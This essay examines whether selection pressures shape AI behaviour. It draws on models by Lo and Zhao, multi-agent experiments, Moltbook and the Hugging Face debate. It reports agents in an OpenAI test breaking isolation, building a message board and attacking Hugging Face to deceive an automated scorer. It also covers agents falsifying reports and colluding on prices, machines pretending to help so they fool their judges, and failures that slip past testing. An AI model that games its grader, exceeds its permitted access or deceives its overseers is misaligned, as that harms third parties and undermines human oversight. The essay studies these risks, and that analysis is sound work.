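In Lo and Zhao's main example, the probability that one action succeeds rises from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new environment. The rest still choose the action 40% of the time, so they lose 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6), or about 0.081, per generation. The table shows how long populations take to eliminate 99% of the loss.

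| Kind of evolution | How behaviour changes | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Individuals never change, and the better-adapted ones leave more offspring | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Individuals also learn, closing 10% of the gap to the best behaviour, and their offspring inherit the improvement | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | Before learning, each generation also tries a change that closes up to half of the gap | 6.2 |
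| Agent-directed, ten variants | Each generation tries ten such changes and keeps the best | 3.9 |

In Darwinian evolution, most of the time passes before well-adapted individuals become the majority. Their ratio to the rest grows by an average factor of about 1.084 per generation, so reaching a majority takes about 114 generations. With Lamarckian inheritance, all individuals improve at once. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so eliminating 99% of the loss means closing 90% of the gap. This takes about 22 generations, because the gap shrinks by 10% in each one.

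In agent-directed evolution, a change closes a quarter of the gap on average, and learning then closes a tenth of what remains. Each generation therefore leaves about 67.5% of the gap it started with, and about 10% of the original gap remains after six generations.

Much of this advantage comes from the model's assumption that every variant moves towards the best behaviour and only the size of the step is random. An agent that tries just one variant has nothing to choose between, so the improvement from 22 generations to 6.2 comes entirely from every step going in the right direction. If half the variants went the wrong way, trying one and always keeping it would bring little or no benefit. The model also leaves out mutation, which would help a Darwinian population that had no well-adapted members. Even under the model's assumptions, Darwinian evolution would be faster in the long run in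 this example if individuals closed less than about 7.8% of the gap per generation by learning.

Real agents fall between the two extremes. Language models wrote useful changes to Core War programs, which random changes usually ruin. But the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine also produced descendants that did worse than their parents.

Lo and Zhao also considered what happens when the evaluator has the wrong target. The agent approaches this target just as quickly as it would approach the right one, and trying more variants gets it there sooner. Suppose the best share is still 60%, but the evaluator prefers 70%. An agent that starts at 40% improves at first by both standards. It passes 60% after about three generations, and from then on its real performance gets worse while its score keeps rising. When it reaches 70%, it is losing about 0.023 per generation.

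In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake, because individuals that choose the action 60% of the time leave more descendants. But their advantage is now so small that, starting from one in 10,000, they would need about 400 generations to become the majority. The correction also requires that agents are copied according to their real success, so it would not happen if a breeder used the same faulty evaluator to decide which agents to copy.

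## Do large groups of AI agents develop behaviour of their own?

Language-model agents, which use a large language model to choose actions over many steps, can pick up behaviour from one another without any change to the model. In experiments, groups of agents have agreed on names that nobody told them to use and have passed on advice about whom to help. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another set up a message board and invented rules for using it. About 700 of them joined an attack on another company.

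### How behaviour spreads without retraining

An agent's behaviour can change after it reads its own notes, a message from another agent, a shared file, or instructions copied from someone else's agent, even though its weights stay the same. Suppose an agent posts the advice "check the price list before you quote". Ten agents read and follow it, and three repeat it in their own messages, so it reaches agents that never saw the original. The advice now works rather like a genome, since agents copy it, sometimes reword it, and behave differently because of it.

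A behaviour can also become common without spreading. If 100 agents run on the same model and meet the same problem, they may find the same solution independently. To establish that they inherited it, a researcher has to show that agents that read the text behave differently from those that didn't.

Some services help agents copy one another. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) mentions EvoMap, where agents share and inherit strategies through a "Genome Evolution Protocol". Sharing provides only inheritance. Evolution by selection would also require some strategies to spread more than others because of what they do.

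### Agreeing on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024, later published in Science Advances) tested whether agents could agree on a name without a coordinator. In the main experiments, 24 agents ran on the same model. A program repeatedly picked two at random, and each chose one of ten letters as a name. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise both lost 50. Each agent could see only its own last five encounters, and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

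Matches were rare at first, but with three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by round 15. Groups using Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, consistent with chance. After one encounter, they nearly always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't. Their choices overall were still about even. The bias appeared in the third encounter. An agent that had failed twice, and whose last partner had chosen M, switched to M 84.8% of the time. When Q and M were swapped in the same history, it switched to Q only 45.1% of the time. M's overall share rose to 56.3%, and agents that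 chose M were then more likely to find a match.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test agents in groups as well as individually. That is sensible, but this bias can also be found in a single agent by giving it different histories and comparing its responses. A test with an empty memory would miss it.

The researchers then tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share needed ranged from 2% (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

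If we treat the letters as the population instead of the agents, this process comes close to meeting the conditions for natural selection. Agents use different letters, copy letters from their partners, and copy some more readily than others. But they can't invent new letters, so once they all agree, there is no variation left to select from. The process is therefore mainly coordination, with a little selection before the agents agree.

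### Passing on advice

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, included selection in their experiment. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds in pairs. In each round, one agent could give some of its units to the other, which received double the amount given. An agent never played the same partner twice, but it could see how its partner had recently treated others. If every agent always gave everything, the average holding would reach 15 units after the first round and double in each of the next 11, ending at 30,720 units.

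After each game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents replaced the others, and each wrote a strategy after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models.

Average holdings rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and they fell slightly with GPT-4o. One Claude strategy from the first generation started by giving 40%, and one from the tenth started by giving 62%. The two GPT-4o examples started with 20% and 6%. Even with Claude, cooperation developed in only three of the five runs. First-generation agents gave at least 50% on average in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold, but five runs are too few to locate it.

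Agents could also pay to reduce another agent's holdings. This option helped the Claude groups somewhat, but Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

The experiment has variation, inheritance and selection, but it doesn't show that selection made the Claude agents more generous. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If the survivors give 50% and an equal number of newcomers give 54%, the average rises by two percentage points, even if the program chose the survivors at random. In the Price equation, this rise belongs to the term for the average difference between originals and copies, not the term for selection.

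To separate the two, researchers can run the same experiment without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) does this by including a neutral condition. Its agents also don't know the rules of their market, so they can't work out a good strategy in advance. However, the paper uses a different game from Vallinder and Hughes, so it doesn't replicate the differences they found between models.

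### Failures that arise between agents

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 15 ways in which groups of agents can fail. Five of them involve agents that pursue their own interests at the group's expense:

| Situation | Failure | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Three sellers compete on price for ten rounds | Prices rise or stay high | 4 of 15 runs |
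| Three agents share cheap computing time | The first agent moves the third ahead of the second | 4 of 6 runs |
| Three agents divide up a project in which two of the three steps pay badly | Nobody takes on one of the steps | 3 of 3 runs |
| One agent tells another what a map shows | It reports false values | 8 of 8 runs |
| A supplier knows the most a buyer will pay | The supplier takes more of the gain from the deal | Up to 68% of the gain |

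Huang and colleagues argue that such failures can't be predicted from a single agent. That is true of the high prices, since a seller can't collude alone, but less clear for the false map reports, which came from one agent that knew the whole map and had its own score to improve. These five experiments compare groups under different conditions and don't test the same agents alone, so they can't show which tendencies the individual agents already had.

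In the pricing experiment, prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none when the sellers were told to value long-term returns, and in three when they also had a patient personality. High prices alone don't prove collusion. Showing collusion would require making one seller undercut the others and checking whether their response makes undercutting unprofitable.

The outcome of the computing experiment depended heavily on the rules. Each of the three agents needed six hours of computing for its first stage and four for its second, but only 20 hours were available at the cheap rate. An agent that finished a stage could move another to the front of the queue. When this was free, the first and third agents tended to help each other and use all the cheap time, so the second couldn't finish. If nobody had used the option, all three would have completed their first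 stage after 18 hours, leaving too little cheap time for a second stage. At the later price, that stage cost $600 and each agent would have had only $500, so none of them would have finished.

None of this is evolution, because the agents in each run inherited nothing from earlier runs. It could become evolution if companies copied the instructions of their most profitable sellers. The patient personality might then spread because it kept prices high, even if no company intended that.

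### Moltbook

People shape how AI agents behave on Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, even though the agents there interact outside an experiment. The site resembles Reddit, with agents posting and commenting while people mostly watch. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people write the files that determine an agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits, and some have used agents to run spam campaigns. An agent may also seem independent because a person told it to act that way. One set of instructions in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) tells the agent to act on its own judgement and not wait for human input.

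*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to separate the agents' own posts from those that people influenced. It uses the timing of an account's posts as a clue, since an agent running on a timer posts at fairly regular intervals and a person who steps in disturbs the pattern. Among 226,938 posts, those from accounts with signs of human influence were concentrated in advertising and spam. Accounts that posted more regularly spread their posts more evenly over technical, philosophical and social subjects. The method can't detect a person who wrote an agent's opinions beforehand and then left it to post on schedule.

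The agents rarely formed relationships. Only 1.09% of the links between them were mutual, meaning both agents had commented on each other's posts, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) discusses whether the activity was social or only looked that way.

*Form Without Function* (2026) compares agents' behaviour before and after changes to the platform's instructions to separate the influence of the instructions from that of the underlying models. The amount of posting, commenting and spam shifted, in some cases overnight, so the study attributes these behaviours to the instructions. The agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same, which suggests they come from the models.

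Moltbook therefore provides little evidence of cultural evolution. Agents could copy one another's posts, but similar models explain their similar vocabulary as easily as copying does. Upvotes might have acted as selection, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of them. But a vote selects a behaviour only if it makes other agents more likely to copy it, and *Form Without Function* found that votes carried little information. Much of what happened on Moltbook looks like imitation of human social media, which the models could have learned in training.

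### The Hugging Face incident

The agents in the Hugging Face incident had a stronger reason to learn from one another. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the required way, which the task creators hadn't intended.

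On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research.

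The agents had worked out the answers to the test but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, hoping to find information that would help them deceive the scorer. METR concludes that this was their main motive, and that stealing solutions mattered less. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 21 in helping other agents.

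Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part for that reason. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's product safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had overlooked several earlier warning signs.

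The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent with a large computing budget sent out about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and others accepted tasks and passed parts of them on. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might give the others useful information.

The volunteers' apparent new goal of helping the group is hard to judge because many of them thought they had already lost their chance to pass, so they had little to lose by helping. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own ambitious version minutes before submitting its work, because it judged the risk to its task too high. Researchers could test how much agents valued the group by offering the same choice to agents that expected to pass. The volunteers may also have been willing to help because of their training. An OpenAI researcher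 told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

The agents didn't evolve during the incident, because successful ones didn't leave more copies of themselves. Many of the most important coordinators stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because of some outside process. The conventions on the message board came closer to evolving. Nobody at OpenAI chose which conventions the agents would copy, so in that respect the board was an open setting.

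Mailboxes are the clearest example. On 9 July, an agent created a place on the board for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent seems to have had the same idea independently, because the main list had become too long. Other agents used this mailbox, and more appeared. One agent looked at another's mailbox seven minutes after it was created, noted in its reasoning that this was a new convention, and copied it. Its own mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

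It is harder to show that mailboxes spread because they worked well. Almost all the agents ran on the same model, and two of them had apparently invented mailboxes separately, so some later mailboxes may also have been invented independently. Researchers could test this by giving new agents the same crowded board, removing the mailboxes for half the agents, and counting how many agents in each half create one.

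Another convention outlasted the agents that started it. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages to prove who had written them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. Agents that found the board later adopted the practice from those messages. This is close to cultural inheritance, although at least one agent trusted a signature without checking it, so agents could copy the use of signatures without the checking that made them useful.

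The evidence is limited because METR had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long records. METR warns that these agents may have exaggerated how well the group was coordinated. Its inquiry also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack. The agents may therefore have been inclined to look for one another before July, and developed only their conventions on the message board.

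## Would natural selection make machines selfish?

Natural selection makes machines selfish only where selfish machines leave more copies than the rest. Wild animals that stay alive and secure food usually have more offspring, so selfishness is common among them. People have often killed aggressive dogs and bred from obedient ones. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about which of these cases AI development resembles, and how long the resemblance will last.

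"Selfish" can describe a machine's behaviour or its goals. The parasitic programs in Tierra harmed their neighbours as they spread, but they had no goals. A machine would be selfish in the everyday sense if it pursued its own survival as a goal, whatever its designers wanted.

### The argument from competition

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI development already meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. There are many AI systems, they differ, and developers keep and copy the features of those that do well. Hendrycks argued that selection usually produces selfish creatures, and that helping evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or between partners that return favours. He thinks these circumstances are unlikely to apply to machines that surpass people in every kind of thinking.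 In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich set out his argument in order to dispute it.

Hendrycks expects selection pressure to come from competition between companies and between countries. Suppose one company's sales agent asks a manager to approve every deal and closes 10 a day, while a rival's agent acts alone, bluffs its customers and closes 15. If profits pay for new agents, the ratio of bluffing agents to the others grows by 50% with every round of investment. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, bluffing agents make up 98% of the total after ten rounds, even though no manager set out to make agents dishonest. Hendrycks predicts that the agents companies and governments adopt "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints".

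### More and less Darwinian

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. These conditions are enough for Hendrycks to claim that selection is at work, but his prediction of selfishness relies on what selection does when nobody directs it.

To describe the difference, they use a framework that Godfrey-Smith published in 2009. He places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", where each dimension measures one way in which a population can be more or less like a textbook case of natural selection. A computer virus that copies itself perfectly is a marginal case, for example, because it reproduces but never varies. These are the dimensions that matter most for AI:

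| | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Source of changes | Blind mutation | Largely engineers who expect a change to help |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from rivals, whose ideas developers borrow |
| What decides which variants multiply | Survival and reproduction in the wild | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

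Copying traits from one line of descent to another weakens selection between the lines. If a company's dishonest agents succeed because they plan well, a rival can copy the planning method into its honest agents, so the method can spread without the dishonesty.

For Boudry and Friederich, the most important factor is who does the selecting. They argue that only blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses what to copy, gives a general reason to expect selfishness. When people choose, the result depends on what those people want.

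The minimal conditions for natural selection don't imply selfishness. In the test of Hamilton's rule, robots evolved with the same algorithm shared or kept their rewards depending on how closely related they were. But selection can favour selfish behaviour even when people do the selecting. In the Lausanne researchers' experiments, unrelated robots evolved to keep their lights off at the food. A breeder can therefore produce selfish behaviour without meaning to, by rewarding individual success and ignoring the harm to others.

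### Dogs and airliners

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. House cats are less domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Animals that escape human control and breed without it are called feral.

Domesticated animals and machines can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that breeders have no general reason to favour machines that put their own survival first, and often have a reason to get rid of them.

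Domestic animals can also be called selfish in a sense that explains very little. Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people like floppy ears. One could also say that the spaniels' genes manipulate people into copying them by producing those ears. Biologists talk this way because a gene can persist for thousands of generations, so it can be treated as if it were pursuing its own survival. Boudry and Friederich think talk of selfish genes is most useful when nobody is doing the selecting.

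Boudry and Friederich object that an intelligent machine that worked out how people were selecting, and hid its selfishness to survive, would already have to be selfish, which is what the argument was meant to prove. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against the trait. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this.

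Programs in Avida were not selfish and did not know about the test for fast copiers, but they evolved to get past it because fast copying was still an advantage everywhere else. AI developers could create a similar conflict if their safety tests penalised bluffing while the market rewarded it.

Competition can also make a technology safer. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, contrary to predictions that competition would erode its standards.

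Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate. It has far more uses than a reactor and can fail in more ways, and engineers understand it less well. AI can also differ from aviation in who bears the risk. Passengers who choose a careless airline risk their own lives, so their choices favour safety. A company that buys a bluffing sales agent profits at its customers' expense, so its choice favours bluffing. Customers and courts could still punish the company, but only if they found out. Aviation therefore shows that competition can reward safety when buyers bear the risk and regulators are strict, but it gives less reason for optimism about uses of AI where neither is true.

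Boudry and Friederich add that selection might not become blind even if machines escaped human control, because a very intelligent machine would probably plan its own improvements instead of leaving them to chance. However, planning removes blind selection only if a single planner is in charge. If many machines redesigned themselves with different aims, the designs that spread fastest would become the most common, whether or not any machine had planned that outcome.

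### Many breeders

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder settings from open ones, which they call "ecosystems", much as Boudry and Friederich distinguish domesticated from feral machines. Müller and colleagues argue that selfish copying in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Tierra supports their claim about parasitism and cheating, but honest signals evolved in NoiseWorld, where the robots' interests coincided.

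They find the comparison with domestic animals too reassuring. People breed cattle for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait weakens the breeder's control. But people select AI for intelligence, the trait that has allowed humans to control other species. Boudry answers that developers have spent decades making chess computers stronger, and the machines are no harder to control now that they beat every grandmaster.

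Chess is a weak test of this, because a chess program can do nothing except choose moves. Developers also select agents for their skill at writing software and finding security flaws, and an agent could use the same skills to get around restrictions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face already had these skills. Boudry is right that skill doesn't by itself provide a motive, but selecting for these skills makes any unwanted goal more dangerous, wherever the goal comes from.

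Müller and colleagues also object that AI has no single breeder, and they argue that selection on it therefore looks more like ecology than husbandry. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A developer may select for obedience, but a social media company may then select for whatever keeps people watching, and criminals for getting past filters.

Boudry, who condensed his essay into a commentary for the same journal in July, replies that breeding by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers with different tastes produced medieval crop varieties without a central programme. He thinks a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI will develop in one direction, such as towards selfishness. Criminals who breed harmful agents do so for their own purposes, just as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, so the harm comes from human intentions,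 not blind evolution.

His classification is correct, but the intentions of individual breeders don't determine what they produce together. Suppose thousands of people copy assistants that they enjoy using, and each flattering assistant leads to three new copies while each candid one leads to two. After ten rounds, the ratio of flattering to candid assistants has grown by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. People chose every copy, but none of them intended to fill the world with flatterers. Darwin called this unconscious selection and treated it as a step between deliberate breeding and natural selection. People could stop it at any time, but they would first have to notice it and agree to act.

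### Failures that breeders cannot see

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that as AI systems become more complex, breeders will have to judge them by their behaviour because they can't understand the inner workings. The reply calls this "phenotypic" testing, after phenotype, the biological term for an organism's observable traits. Such testing can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

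Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). If customers then give copies of the agent a million tasks a day, they can expect ten disasters a day. Müller and colleagues add that there is a trade-off between how useful a system is and how easily people can control it, which makes the problem worse.

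In his response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that people will probably have to judge AI from the outside and that this is risky. But he points out that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. As an example of the dangers, he and Friederich mention in their earlier paper that potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous plants by reactivating a dormant gene.

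That reply shows only that people have long bred things without understanding them. A poisonous potato harms the people who eat it, and growers can destroy the variety, whereas a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy, and one event could trigger it everywhere at once. But developers can stop a model and inspect it in ways that no breeder could inspect a bull, and they can run the same test on it thousands of times. Neither side has estimated how often rare failures would get past such testing, so this part of the dispute remains open.

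The two sides also disagree about how to act on uncertain risks. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the declaration because they think the only acceptable policy is to prepare for the worst outcome, given that some experts believe society could collapse.

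Boudry objects that this covers the risks of a technology but not the harm of doing without it. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, and that suspending the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots was a mistake because COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He notes that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a persistent critic of the precautionary principle, still accepts a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

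Boudry's objection is strong against the rule of preparing for the worst, which could justify banning almost anything that some expert fears. The objection is weaker against a ban on releasing agents that copy themselves, because such a ban would give up few known benefits, and Boudry supports it. The argument over precaution therefore matters mainly for broader restrictions on AI development.

### Can a machine have goals?

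Boudry thinks much of the fear of AI comes from using the word "goal" for two different things. An animal's goals are drives that it has in every situation and that belong to a self it tries to preserve, while a program's goals are narrow targets that depend on the task and involve no self. If nobody asks a language model anything, he says, it will do nothing indefinitely. He also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who observes that many AI products are temporary combinations of specialised models, with no lasting individual whose interests they could serve.

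Boudry applies the same reasoning to deception. A moth whose wings imitate a predator's eyes doesn't intend to deceive anyone, but its genes benefit because successful deception leaves more copies of them. A language model that seems to deceive a user after its release gains nothing comparable. In his view, it only appears to deceive, because it has learned to continue stories in which people deceive each other.

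The opposite view is that attributing goals to a machine is justified when it helps predict the machine's behaviour. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, defends talk of AI motivations as "useful and predictive" in a passage that Boudry quotes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. For example, one can predict a chess program's next move without knowing its code, by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

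Attributing a goal to a machine is useful only if it predicts something that a simpler description misses, as when the CoinRun agent went through the wall and kept going right. Prediction alone is too low a standard, because one could also predict that a dropped stone will land by saying that it wants to reach the ground, and gravity explains this just as well. Langosco and colleagues' test for goal misgeneralisation applies the stricter standard.

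By that standard some machines have goals, and even narrow goals can lead to a lot of damage. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to deceive a scorer. That goal came from their task and lasted only as long as the task, so it fits Boudry's description of a program's goal. Nothing suggests that most of them cared about their own survival, but they pursued the goal for days and tried many ways of reaching it.

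Boudry's account of deception also leaves out what happens before a model's release. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for misleading a grader, so deception can result from training and not only from imitation. This feedback loop changes the behaviour of one network rather than multiplying copies of a successful deceiver.

His argument is much stronger against the claim that present systems are selfish. Boudry and Friederich call a machine selfish, in a sense close to the human one, if it understands its own situation and its continued existence is among its unconditional goals. Researchers could test for this by giving an agent a task that it can complete only by deleting itself and all its copies. An agent that values survival only as a means, as Omohundro predicts, should accept, because surviving wouldn't help it complete the task. If an agent kept refusing however the researchers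 worded the task, that would be some evidence of a survival drive like an animal's.

### When helping people pays

In his 1863 letter, Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) to investigate when this would be true. The model depends on the difference between average growth and long-run growth.

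Suppose a population of AI agents doubles in a good year and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in a bad one, and both are equally likely. The average factor is 1.2, but the population shrinks in the long run, because one good year and one bad year together multiply it by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, or about 0.89 per year (√0.8). A cautious population that stays the same size in good years and grows by a factor of 1.1 in bad ones has a lower average factor, 1.05, but it grows in the long run, by a factor of about 1.05 per year (√1.1). If both start with 1,000 agents, after ten good years and ten bad ones the first has 107 and the cautious one has 2,594.

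A mixed population can grow faster than either of the others. If 70% of the agents in each generation behave cautiously and 30% take the risk, the population grows by a factor of 1.3 in good years and shrinks to 0.89 of its size in bad ones. In the long run, it grows by a factor of about 1.08 per year.

In Lo and Zhao's model, helping people is a form of caution. They divide AI into lineages, whose members share the same weights and equipment, and follow them through cycles of training and deployment. In a normal cycle, members that help people leave fewer copies, because helping uses up resources. Occasionally a shock, such as a flaw in the shared weights or a power failure, hits the whole lineage, and its members need repair. If people prefer to repair the members that have helped them, helping insures against these shocks.

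Let p be the chance of a shock in each cycle, c the share of its copies that a member gives up by helping, and s the accuracy with which people direct repairs to those that helped. An accuracy of 0.5 means that they don't distinguish at all. Finally, let a be the lineage's ability to repair itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. If s is above 0.5, and people reward members only through repairs, selection favours a lineage in which the share of members that help is

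f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a) / (2s − 1).

If the result is below 0, no members help, and if it is above 1, all of them do. The term p/c is the value of the insurance. The rest measures how much protection a member can get without paying for it, either because people repair it by mistake or because the lineage repairs itself. With a 5% chance of a shock and a cost of 10%, the formula gives these results:

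| How accurately people direct repairs | Self-repair, compared with people's repairs | Share of members that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 50% |
| 95% | None | 45% |
| 95% | A fifth as much | 24% |
| 95% | Half as much | 0% |
| 70% | None | 0% |

Dependence on people is therefore not enough to make Butler's prediction true. In the last row, the machines can't recover without people, but selection still favours those that never help, because people make too many mistakes about which ones to repair. It also isn't enough for helpful machines to make people richer and better able to maintain AI in general, since unhelpful lineages would benefit just as much without giving up anything to help.

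People can do better by also rewarding helpful machines in normal times. If the reward is a fraction B of the copies a member would otherwise leave, selection favours helping by every member when (2s − 1)B is at least c. With an accuracy s of 95% and a cost c of 10%, a reward of just over 11% is enough. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, with accuracy in the role of relatedness.

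Selection can also undermine helping in several ways:

- If a lineage can spend resources on repairing itself, and this protects it better than helping people does, selection favours spending everything on self-repair. Helping disappears abruptly once self-repair becomes the better investment.
- A growing AI population may have to share a fixed amount of human repair work, so each member gets less of it.
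- Telling helpful machines from unhelpful ones takes effort. If everyone benefits equally from the results, people who don't make the effort do better than those who do.

Even if some helping survives, it may not be enough for people. Suppose an unhelpful machine harms people as much as a helpful one benefits them. Then, ignoring any growth people would have without AI, the human population will shrink once machines greatly outnumber people, unless more than half the machines help. The 24% in the table is far below that. If the machines could also outgrow people without human repairs, the human population in the model would eventually decline to zero.

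If the machines can't repair themselves at all, this doesn't happen. When the number of people falls, they make fewer repairs, the next shocks shrink the AI population, and people recover. When machines have some ability to repair themselves, chance can decide the outcome. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions but different shocks, the share of helpful machines reached the level people needed within ten human generations in 52% of runs.

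Lo and Zhao also look at breeders who punish machines they judge unhelpful by making fewer copies of them. In their example, a machine loses 10% of its copies by helping and 15% by pretending to help, and judges are wrong 10% of the time. With a penalty of 10%, unhelpful machines do best, and with a penalty of 30%, honest helpers do. With a penalty of 90%, pretenders do best, because honest helpers sometimes receive the penalty by mistake while pretenders always avoid it. This qualifies Boudry and Friederich's view of breeding, since a stricter breeder may end up with less honest machines.

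Lo and Zhao describe the model's thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and nobody has good estimates of the quantities in it. The model also assumes that members of a lineage decide independently whether to help. Copies of the same AI model often behave alike, and if they all made the same choice, a lineage could no longer gain by mixing helping with not helping. Selection would then generally favour either always helping or never helping. Finally, the model describes only behaviour, and a lineage could help people half the time without any of its members having a goal, kind or selfish.

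### Could people and AI become one individual?

In Lo and Zhao's model, people and machines are separate populations that affect each other. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the biologist Paul Rainey considers whether they could instead become a single unit of selection. Separate organisms have merged in this way before. One kind of microbe came to live inside another, and their descendants now reproduce together as the complex cells of animals and plants.

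Rainey distinguishes such changes from new ways of storing and passing on information. Writing greatly changed human societies, but it didn't create a new kind of individual. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), he and Michael Hochberg argue that as people and AI grow more dependent on each other, they could come to function as one individual, with selection acting on the combination.

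For that to happen, combinations of people and AI would have to meet the conditions for natural selection, which they hardly do now. Most people get their AI from the same few companies, so two families may use identical systems. Children also don't have to keep the AI their parents used.

Inheritance within families could make AI less selfish. If an assistant could spread only from parents to their children, it would leave more copies only when the family had more descendants, so an assistant that harmed the family would usually spread less. An assistant that anyone could download would not depend on its users' descendants to spread. But inherited assistants would not necessarily make people happier, because selection would favour those that led to more children, whether or not they improved people's lives.

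The process would also be slow. Suppose 1% of families have an assistant that helps them raise 2.2 children on average, while all others raise 2. If every child inherits a copy, families with the assistant grow by 10% per generation relative to the rest and become a majority after 49 generations, or about 1,200 years. A popular download can reach a majority of families in weeks. People and AI may become deeply dependent on each other long before 1,200 years have passed, but selection on families would contribute little to this unless something stopped AI from spreading in other ways.

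### What both sides accept

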